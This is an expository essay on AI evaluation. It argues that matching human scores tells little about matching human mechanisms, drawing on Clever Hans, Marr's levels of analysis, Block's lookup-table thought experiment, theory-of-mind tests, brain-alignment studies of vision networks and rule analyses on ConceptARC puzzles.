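# Why matching human outcomes tells us little about matching human mechanisms in AI evaluation

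## Outcomes, mechanisms and the ways two systems can match

People often call an artificial intelligence (AI) system "human-level" when its outcomes match those of humans, for example when it scores as well as they do on an exam, grades essays as teachers do, or beats strong players at a game. An outcome is whatever an evaluation scores, such as an answer, a grade, a win, a change in someone's opinion or a refusal to help with something harmful. A mechanism is the set of steps and representations inside a system that produce its outcome. A representation is a scheme for encoding information, as numerals encode numbers. Equal outcomes can lead people to conclude that the mechanisms are alike too. Psychologists and philosophers debated that inference long before anyone applied it to language models, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

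### Clever Hans

The best-known warning against inferring matching mechanisms from matching outcomes is the case of Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin in 1904 by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and appeared to add, multiply, read and identify musical notes. Fraud seemed unlikely, because the horse also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and found none, but they did not try to settle whether Hans could think.

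The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated that question in a series of experiments in October and November. His simplest control, as Pfungst (1911) reports in *Clever Hans*, was to have the questioner ask questions without knowing the answers. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans tapped the right total in 3 of 31 trials. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right. With number cards, Hans was correct 8% of the time when nobody present could see the card and 98% of the time when the questioner knew what was on it.

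Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. (Smaller blinders had left 39 of 108 trials undecided because the horse strained to look around them. Those blinders probably explain a newspaper report that Hans could answer with blinders on.) Hans was responding to tiny movements that people didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up almost imperceptibly, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could produce it on purpose and get any number he liked.

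At the exhibitions, somebody who knew the answer normally stood where the horse could see them. Under those conditions, "Hans adds" and "Hans watches for a head movement" predict the same taps, so more exhibitions could not have shown which explanation was right. Pfungst made progress by finding conditions under which the two explanations predict different taps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends the same strategy for AI in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

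### A table and a procedure

Two adding devices can give the same answers by different methods. Suppose one stores a table of 10,000 entries, the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. For 47 + 38, it looks up row 47, column 38, and finds 85. The other works digit by digit from the right, as schoolchildren do. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which also gives 85.

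As long as the questions stay in that range, we can't tell the devices apart by their answers. But the table has no entry for 147 + 238, while the procedure repeats the same step on a third column and gets 385. A table for all numbers of up to three digits would need a million entries, and one for numbers of up to *n* digits would need 10²ⁿ. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table large enough to hold a conversation by looking up each reply. The procedure also contains a table, but only of the hundred sums of single digits. It can add numbers of any length because it has a rule for carrying and for reusing that table on each column.

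The standard scheme for describing such differences comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, and explained them with a supermarket cash register:

- **Computational theory: what the device computes, and why.** The register adds because the rules that shoppers expect happen to define addition. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase.
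- **Representation and algorithm: how it computes it.** An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Cash registers usually use decimal digits and carrying, but binary digits would also work.
- **Hardware: what physically carries out the steps.** A child and a cash register may follow the same carrying algorithm, one with neurons and the other with transistors.

For numbers up to 99, the table and the carrying procedure compute the same function using different algorithms, and they could run on identical chips. When people ask whether an AI system "works like" a person, they are mostly asking about the algorithm, which is Marr's middle level.

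Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Corrupting one cell of the addition table makes one answer wrong, whereas deleting the carry from the units column of the procedure makes 4,500 of the 10,000 answers too low by exactly ten. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio applied this kind of evidence to their own work. They had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. The same kind of experiment favoured their second algorithm, which computes the same thing by different steps.

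### Weak and strong equivalence

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguishes two ways a model can match a person. The model is weakly equivalent if it only reproduces the person's input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also produces that behaviour by the same algorithm. In *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) gives the full requirement for strong equivalence as the same function, algorithm and architecture. "Architecture" here means the basic operations available to a system and the way it stores and retrieves information, not its physical material, so a computer could in principle be strongly equivalent to a brain.

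The table and the carrying procedure are weakly equivalent for numbers from 0 to 99, but beyond that range they are not equivalent at all. A claim of weak equivalence is therefore incomplete without a stated range of inputs. Even agreement over an unlimited range would not identify the algorithm. A binary adder and a decimal one agree on every sum that fits in their memory, but they take different steps. Buller notes in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that if one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many do. For example, any procedure that ends with "add *n*" could be changed to end with "add 2*n* − *n*". Its answers would stay the same, but it would pass through different intermediate states. Because the answers are identical by construction, only evidence that bears on those states could distinguish the two procedures.

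Dawson's example of a merely weak match is PARRY, an early program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype, and forty other psychiatrists who read the transcripts did no better than chance at picking out the program. Strictly, this result shows less than weak equivalence, because it leaves open whether any actual patient would have given PARRY's reply to a particular question.

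Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) nevertheless class it as at most weakly equivalent to people, partly because it often still fits people's choices after experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. Those people had read the original instructions and presumably acted on them, so if Centaur can match their choices without the instructions, the match probably has some other source.

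### Performance, competence and what a test measures

The distinction between performance and competence, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, helps describe what a test can show about a system. Performance is observed behaviour on a test, such as accuracy, and competence is the general ability the test is supposed to reveal. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the gap with two students. One cheats and passes without knowing the subject, and the other knows it but fails from anxiety.

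The adding devices can illustrate both cases. Suppose the carrying procedure has a display with room for only two digits, so it shows every total of 100 or more incorrectly. On the full set of 10,000 sums it scores 50.5%, while the table, which has a wider display, scores 100%. Anyone ranking the devices by score would conclude the table is much better at addition. Yet the procedure needs only a wide enough display to add numbers of any length, whereas the table would need a new entry for every new sum.

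Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models worry far more about success without competence than about failure despite competence, although psychologists guard against both when they test people. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for "species-fair" tests, which give humans and machines comparable constraints so that superficial differences are not mistaken for deep ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while a model gets only the question. It also notes that a model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, even though the probabilities it assigns to alternative answers show the relevant competence.

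The human score also depends on who is tested and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of abstract visual puzzles, warns that its average describes paid online workers at a particular rate of pay. Higher rewards for correct answers, tighter time limits or a broader sample might have changed that average. A machine that "reaches the human average" has matched the score of that group under those conditions.

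A good score supports a claim about competence only if the test has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, Mitchell says that a benchmark for analogical reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores predict the more general ability. Validity also depends on who takes the test. An exam of two-digit sums is a reasonable test of addition for ten-year-olds, because hardly any child would memorise 10,000 answers. A child who passes has almost certainly learned to carry, and will manage three-digit sums as well. A machine with plenty of storage could memorise all the answers, so passing the same exam doesn't show that it can add other numbers. Mitchell makes the same criticism of giving AI systems IQ tests and medical licensing exams, which rest on assumptions about human test-takers that may not hold for machines.

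### Three claims in one phrase

"Human-level" can mean that a system gets the same score as people, has the same ability, or works in the same way. The adding devices show that some of these claims can be true without the others. Each row below compares one device with a child who has learned to carry.

| Device | Same score on two-digit sums? | Same general ability to add? | Same way of working? |
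|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 10,000 sums | Yes | No | No |
| Computer adding in binary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cash register carrying in decimal | Yes | Yes | Same algorithm, perhaps different basic operations |

The claim that two systems have equal scores is usually weaker than a claim of weak equivalence. A person and a machine can each get 80 questions right out of 100 whether they miss the same 20 or entirely different ones. If they miss entirely different ones, one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions.

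A claim about ability also covers questions that weren't on the test, so it needs evidence beyond the total score. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, draws on a definition by Harding and Sharadin. They hold that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success is no coincidence. The last condition is meant to exclude memorisation and gaming of the test. The addition table is perfectly reliable within its range, but its answers there are stored, so its record doesn't show how it would do on sums outside that range.

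Claims about how a system works are a separate matter, because a mechanism can be general without being human. Pylyshyn points out that computers routinely do arithmetic in a completely different way from the one taught in school, since binary operations are faster and more convenient for them. The difference matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants a model of how children add, but not to a shopkeeper. Denying that a computer can add because it does not carry in decimal would be an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias, the mistake of dismissing a capacity because a system achieves it in an unfamiliar way.

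Richardson and colleagues go further and set Pylyshyn's standard aside as a goal for AI. They doubt that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, will ever implement the same algorithm as a brain, and they see value in more than one way of being intelligent. They rename his standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match in features of the process, such as whether a system makes attempts and revises them. Meeting this looser standard still takes more than general ability. A binary adder that adds correctly but never drafts or revises anything would not meet it.

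## Can equal scores show that two systems work alike?

People seldom spell out the step from an equal score to an equal mechanism. Written out, it is a short argument:

1. The system matches humans on the test.
2. A system that did not work as humans do would be unlikely to match them.
3. So the system probably works as humans do.

This kind of reasoning mostly works when people apply it to each other, but when they apply it to machines, either premise can be false. Less obviously, the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true.

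### What a matching score leaves out

Some of the best-known matches between people and language models come from tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a study by Kosinski that compared 11 language models with children on two kinds of story. In one, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that holds popcorn, and the question is what the character thinks is inside. In the other, someone moves an object while the character is out of the room, and the question is where the character will look for it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

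Premise 1 is true of that average, though the model and the children may have failed on different stories. Ullman also found that models failed after small changes to such stories that a person would handle easily. If the bag is made transparent, for instance, the character can see the popcorn, so the label no longer matters. Those models are now several years old, and newer ones may well handle the same changes. Still, the failures show that a match on the standard stories did not guarantee a match on close variants.

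Test conditions can also create or hide a match. Hu and colleagues point out that companies may keep updating a commercial model on new test items. Its scores then rise while the underlying computation stays the same. A model can also fail an altered story because the story requires general reasoning beyond theory of mind. Different tests have led to opposite conclusions. He and colleagues found that models did worse as beliefs became more deeply nested (what Anna thinks Ben thinks, and so on), while Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than humans at six levels of nesting.

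Many people would also fail some of the test items given to language models. To show that the models lack grammar, Murphy and colleagues told the models that "glart" can mean either a kind of alien or the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald say they weren't sure how to answer. They tried the question on newer models in 2026 and judged the replies excellent.

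### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind comes from people using the phrase to mean two different things. People infer someone's state of mind from that person's actions. A model matches their behaviour if it infers the same state of mind from the same actions, and it matches their computation if it also does so in the same way. Matching behaviour is close to Pylyshyn's weak equivalence, while matching computation requires the shared algorithm that is part of strong equivalence.

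Most of the favourable studies, in their reading, show models giving the answers people give. Most of the unfavourable ones use altered stories to argue that the models do not reach those answers as people do. Both groups can be right. But a wrong answer to an altered story is still behaviour. It shows that the model's answers differ from people's when a wider range of inputs is tested, and researchers infer from this that the two compute differently. Passing the altered stories would not show that they compute alike, since different algorithms can give the same answers over any range of inputs.

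Computation-matching is also difficult because psychologists disagree about what people compute. On the classic account, people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they use it in reverse to infer beliefs and desires from actions. If Sally wanted her sandwich and believed it was on the table, she would go to the table. So when she goes there, people infer that she probably believes the sandwich is on the table. Other psychologists propose that people simulate the decision by imagining themselves in Sally's place, or that they read mental states fairly directly from visible features of behaviour. Until psychologists settle this debate, there is no single account of how humans do it to test a model against.

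Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to illustrate how a test can lose its meaning. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and sets it before a mirror. Touching one's own forehead counts as evidence of recognising oneself. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The test may work for children, who don't have that rule built in, and still show nothing about the robot. The engineer therefore doesn't have to conclude that either the robot recognises itself or the test was never any good for children. Kosinski's study offered the same choice for theory of mind.

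An examiner could expose this robot by painting a red dot on a wall, because the robot would touch its own forehead again. Could another machine lack the ability being tested, as this robot does, and still pass every further check?

### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a machine could, at least in principle, match human conversation without working the way a person does. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block removed the judge and attacked the resulting view, that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

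Block describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a large and clever team could in principle record all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It will always reply sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its replies is the team's.

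Block accepted that a system could be intelligent without a human mechanism. He also imagined Martians who behave just as we do but whose psychology differs from ours throughout. For example, humans might reason directly in English while Martians first translate each sentence into a logical notation. Calling the Martians unintelligent because of this difference would be chauvinism. The machine and the Martians are both counterexamples to the idea that matching behaviour guarantees a human mechanism, but only the machine is a counterexample to the idea that it guarantees intelligence.

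One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates how many conversations are possible. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's talk. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long a test such a machine could pass given the limits on storing and moving information. A later summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the maximum at a few seconds.

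Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if it is impractical. But his reply is much weaker against premise 2, which says only that a system working differently would be *unlikely* to match us. A machine that cannot exist doesn't make such a match any more likely. In a shorter article, Shieber similarly concedes that intelligence does not follow logically from passing the test, but argues that the test can reveal the extra conditions that intelligence requires.

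Outcomes can therefore rule out some mechanisms if we also know how much the machine can store. For instance, a device that correctly adds any two 15-digit numbers cannot be using a table of stored totals. Block makes a related point against the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Anyone who adds that requirement to the definition of intelligence is setting a condition on internal processing, and has given up the idea that behaviour alone is enough.

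McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to Block's verdict that the table is no more intelligent than a toaster. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a giant table, much as software engineers trade memory for speed, without a team of writers. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott sees no reason to deny that the table is too. He adds that a convincing table would need to store more than Block's description suggests, including a delay for every character it types, because Aunt Bertha, the person it imitates, would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott's argument may well show that the table is intelligent, but looking up a reply is still a different process from working one out, even when both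 produce the same reply.

The pure table is an extreme case, and real language models are probably not pure tables. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses whether they act as look-up tables and cites evidence that large models can store individual training examples alongside more general features. A system that memorises some answers and computes others is physically ordinary. So is Block's other example, a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and carries the second's reply back to the first. He is certain to score one point across the two games, from either a win and a loss or two draws, and all he needs to know about chess is how to copy a move.

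### How far a match should move an estimate

Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on how often systems that work differently from us still match our scores. To use invented numbers, suppose that before any test, the probability that a system has a human-like mechanism is 0.20. The system would match the human score with probability 0.90 if it had such a mechanism, and 0.60 if it did not.

Picture 1,000 systems of this kind. Two hundred are human-like, and 180 of them match. Eight hundred are not, and 480 of them match. Of the 660 matching systems, 180 are human-like, which is about 27%. The match has raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.27. In symbols, with *H* for a human-like mechanism and *M* for a match:

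P(*H* | *M*) = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.27

A high score is weak evidence that a system works like a human, because systems that work differently usually get one too. The probability of a match is 0.90 for systems that work like humans and 0.60 for those that don't, a ratio of only 1.5. If developers train their systems on material resembling the test until 90% of the unlike systems also match, the ratio falls to 1, and a match leaves the estimated probability that a system works like a human at 0.20.

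The 660 matching systems could then take a second test designed to separate the two kinds, perhaps by using altered stories or by checking whether a model does more processing on the problems that people find hard. If human-like systems pass it with probability 0.85 and others with probability 0.20, we would expect 153 of the 180 human-like systems and 96 of the 480 others to pass. About 61% of the systems that pass both tests would then be human-like. Failing the second test would also be informative, because only 27 of the 411 systems that fail it, or about 7%, would be human-like.

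The figure of 61% assumes that the two tests are independent given the mechanism, meaning that among systems of the same kind, passing one test makes passing the other neither more nor less likely. This assumption is easy to violate. If the altered stories resemble the originals, a trick that works on the originals may work on both. Similarly, a dozen benchmarks that can all be passed with the same trick may provide little more evidence than one. In the worst case, all 160 unlike systems that can pass the harder test (20% of the 800) are among the 480 that passed the easier one. If the human-like systems still pass as before, they make up 153 of the 313 systems that pass both tests, or about 49%.

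In the same example, the conclusion can fail even when both premises are true. Suppose only 30% of the unlike systems match humans, so any one of them is unlikely to match. Of the 1,000 systems, 240 unlike ones and 180 human-like ones then match, so a matching system is still more likely than not to work differently from us. With these numbers, the conclusion holds only if fewer than 22.5% of unlike systems match. The argument needs a further premise about how common human-like mechanisms were to begin with.

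We have good grounds for that premise when we judge other people. Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that when a person reports being in pain, we rely on the words and also on our knowledge that the speaker has a nervous system like ours, learned what pain is while growing up, and shares our evolutionary history. In the example, we could represent this knowledge by starting at 0.95 instead of 0.20. The same weak test then raises the probability to about 0.97. An examiner who is rarely wrong about people may credit the exam, even though nearly all the confidence was justified before the exam began.

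### Do hard tasks force similar solutions?

The best defence of premise 2 is that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. If a task is demanding enough, perhaps only a few mechanisms can manage it, and the systems that succeed will tend to resemble one another. Researchers call this the contravariance principle. In the example, it means that a harder test removes far more of the 480 unlike systems than of the 180 human-like ones.

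In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald appeal to this sort of convergence when they propose language models as "model systems" for studying human language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to the article's 25 commentaries, they point to cases where networks with different designs arrive at similar representations, to parallels between image networks and the visual system, and to features of transformers that turn out to resemble models of human working memory in sentence processing.

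Two learners can produce the same sentence by following different rules. To turn "The bird can sing" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who saw only simple sentences might adopt the rule "move the first auxiliary verb" or the rule "move the auxiliary of the main clause". Both give "Can the bird sing?" They differ on "The bird that can fly can sing", where the first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical "Can the bird that fly can sing?" McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that an older type of network learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. The data were consistent with both rules, and the training objective determined which one the models learned.

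Several commentators doubt the whole approach. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) contend that the models analyse strings of words probabilistically, while human language rests on an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn from sound but represent more than sounds. This seems right, but it only removes a reason to think convergence impossible and leaves open whether it occurs.

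Bowers and Mitchell (2025) report in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that language models often learn artificial languages whose rules no human language uses as easily as they learn real ones. If the models had human biases, they should struggle with these languages. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored one of the central studies, dispute Bowers and Mitchell's account of it and say that every impossible language it tested was harder to learn than English. They add that in an experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. Ease of learning such languages may therefore not distinguish models from people as clearly as Bowers and Mitchell suppose.

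The difference in training data is another reason for doubt. The commentary *A promise of LLMs* compares roughly 30 trillion words for a language model with roughly 100 million for a person, a ratio of 300,000 to 1. The contravariance principle applies to systems that face the same hard problem, but learning English from a childhood's worth of speech is arguably much harder than learning it from most of the internet. The easier problem may have solutions that a child could never reach.

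Resnik (2026) raises the most direct objection to premise 2 in *Are Language Models Models?*, which assesses the models at each of Marr's three levels and finds the case for treating them as models of human cognition inadequate at all three. In Futrell and Mahowald's account of the commentary, Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also thinks language is a poor candidate for convergence because it splits into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald think psycholinguists have exaggerated that division, and cite evidence that people process sound, grammar and meaning together.

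Futrell and Mahowald reply to the shark example that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from studying a shark. They surely would, but the comparison can be useful even if the mechanisms differ. If anything, the example supports Resnik, since catching fish at sea is hard and evolution found at least two good ways of doing it. Futrell and Mahowald grant that convergence may be possible in theory without happening in practice, and they want more research to find out.

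### Accurate image models and the visual brain

Researchers can check this more directly in vision, because they can compare artificial networks with recordings from the brain. They show the same images to a network and to an animal, usually a macaque monkey, and fit a formula that predicts the activity of the animal's neurons from the activity of the network's units. The network's neural alignment is how well the formula predicts the neurons' activity for images held back from the fitting, usually after a correction for noise in the recordings. If hard tasks force similar solutions, networks should become better aligned as they get better at recognising objects.

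For some years, scores on object recognition did give some indication of whether a network worked like the brain. About a decade ago, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to classify objects predicted neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, better than networks trained directly to predict those neurons. Networks that classified objects more accurately also tended to predict the neurons better. This is evidence that outcomes carry information about mechanisms, since nobody had trained the classification networks to resemble a brain.

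*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with their scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses. Brain-Score results rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses, and fell as accuracy increased further. In a second comparison covering hundreds of networks, 111 classified objects within the range of human accuracy and four did better than humans. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted neural responses no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

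The same team compared which parts of an image people and networks relied on. Participants highlighted the regions they found useful for recognising an object, and the researchers mapped how strongly each pixel affected each network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Networks more accurate than that one matched people less well, often relying on backgrounds, overall image statistics or labels in the picture.

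Other researchers got a flatter curve. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, first posted in 2024, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and compared them with recordings from four visual areas. They also measured behavioural alignment, which here means how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects resembles that of primates, a stricter standard than equal accuracy. With training compute *C* in units of 10¹³ operations and 1 as a perfect score, the fitted curves were:

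- neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁶
- behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶

With more compute, neural alignment approaches a ceiling of 0.48. Behavioural alignment approaches 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Gokce and Schrimpf acknowledge that extrapolating that far is risky. Within the range they tested, however, the networks' mistakes kept becoming more like those of primates, while their predictions of neural activity hardly improved. This is a problem for the convergence defence because even a detailed match in behaviour could improve without a corresponding gain in internal similarity.

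The newest study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), gives more support to the older view. It used eight datasets, including human brain scans and recordings from macaques. Alignment again levelled off as training grew. But among networks trained on ImageNet or EcoSet, a similar collection, the more accurate ones still had higher average alignment. The gains shrank at the highest accuracies, but alignment did not fall.

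Several differences between the studies could explain why one team sees a fall where another sees a plateau or a slow rise:

- **The networks.** Linsley and colleagues included networks trained on huge collections of internet images and text, which may have learned shortcuts that ImageNet alone does not teach. The accuracy comparison in the 2026 study covers networks trained on ImageNet or EcoSet.
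- **The summary.** The downward trend on Brain-Score follows the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy. The 2026 study averages each network's alignment over many brain areas and datasets, so a decline in one area could disappear into the average.
- **The recordings.** An earlier study, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found a decline across 135 networks using two monkeys, 14 images for each, and neurons in regions that respond strongly to faces. The largest dataset in the 2026 study has 70,000 images.
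- **The formula.** Gokce and colleagues found that alignment scores climb steadily as researchers use more recordings to fit the formula that links network to brain. Part of any score therefore reflects the fitting and not the network.

Small samples cannot fully explain the decline, because it also appears on Brain-Score, the source of Gokce and Schrimpf's benchmarks. The choice of networks and the way of summarising them seem more likely causes, but no study has yet varied these one at a time. The teams agree that among the most accurate networks, extra accuracy brings little or no extra neural alignment. We can therefore infer very little about how brain-like a network is from a rise in its object-recognition accuracy from 80% to human level, though a rise from 30% to 75% is somewhat informative.

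Gokce and colleagues also found that networks with quite different designs reach similar levels of alignment, and they suggest that training pushes networks towards a common way of representing images. That may be true, but equal alignment alone doesn't show it, because two networks could predict the same share of neural activity from different features. Gokce and colleagues caution that better prediction does not by itself show that the mechanisms correspond.

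The clearest evidence that equally accurate systems can work differently comes from deliberately changing how a network recognises objects. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects while also rewarding them for relying on the image regions that people had marked as important. The method is designed to do this without reducing accuracy. In the 2023 study, six networks trained this way predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks. An ordinary vision transformer often relied on watermarks and backgrounds, while one of the same design trained with this method relied mostly on the object.

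## Reasoning benchmarks and correct answers from unintended rules

The vision transformer that relied on watermarks and backgrounds was using shortcuts, which are rules that work on the test items but not on the wider class of cases those items represent. Researchers have to infer an image network's shortcuts from the pixels that affect its decisions. They can check language models more directly, because these models can write out a rule or steps along with the answer. Researchers can then judge the answer and the reasoning separately, although the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

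### Grid puzzles with a hidden rule

The computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. It gets credit only if every cell is right. Chollet built the puzzles from concepts that people acquire very early or may be born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He wanted ARC to measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a set of 100 puzzles at its high-effort setting.

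In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that do well on such puzzles have found the intended rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for 480 tasks in all. They asked o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce each output grid and state the rule in ordinary language. They compared the models' answers with grids and rules from online participants in an earlier study.

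Team members then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule uses some other pattern but still fits all the demonstrations, so it isn't a mistake given what the solver has seen. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the transformation removes the highest and the lowest object and keeps the rest. One person and the three models stated these rules for it:

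| Solver | Rule, in brief | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

The colour numbers in Gemini's rule come from the way the models received the puzzle. People saw pictures, but in the standard version for models each grid is an array of digits, with 3 for green, 5 for grey and so on. The digits are arbitrary, but Gemini's rule depended on their order. The rule fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid for the test.

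A second puzzle shows how checking only the answer can miss an unintended rule. The input is a single line of coloured cells, and the output is the colour in the middle. A participant wrote "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, put them in ascending order and take the second, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer on the test grid.

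For example, a model would receive an invented line of green, grey and light blue cells as 3, 5, 8. Each number occurs once, and 5 is both the second smallest number and the one in the middle position. Swapping the first two cells gives 5, 3, 8. The middle cell is now green, or 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5. A person looking for the middle cell would find the new line about as easy as the old one.

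Adding test grids does not always expose such a rule. In one ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells it fills divided by the area of the smallest box around it. The bottom shape tends to have a low density because other shapes cover part of it. This rule would have given the correct answer on all of the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail if a thin outline lay on top of a solid square, because the outline would have the lower density.

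### What the stated rules add to the scores

The models had one attempt at each task. In some runs they could write and run Python code, shown here as "tools". These are the percentages of correct grids at medium reasoning effort:

| Solver | Digits, no tools | Digits, tools | Images, no tools | Images, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
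| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

When given the grids as digits, o3 slightly outscored people who saw them as pictures. But in the runs with tools, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, and about 19% for Claude.

The overall scores match, but the scores on individual concepts differ widely. In puzzles about counting, o3 with tools got 80% right and people got 61%. In puzzles about cleaning up a noisy pattern, o3 got 47% and people got 89%. o3's overall average would therefore be a poor predictor of its results on new clean-up puzzles.

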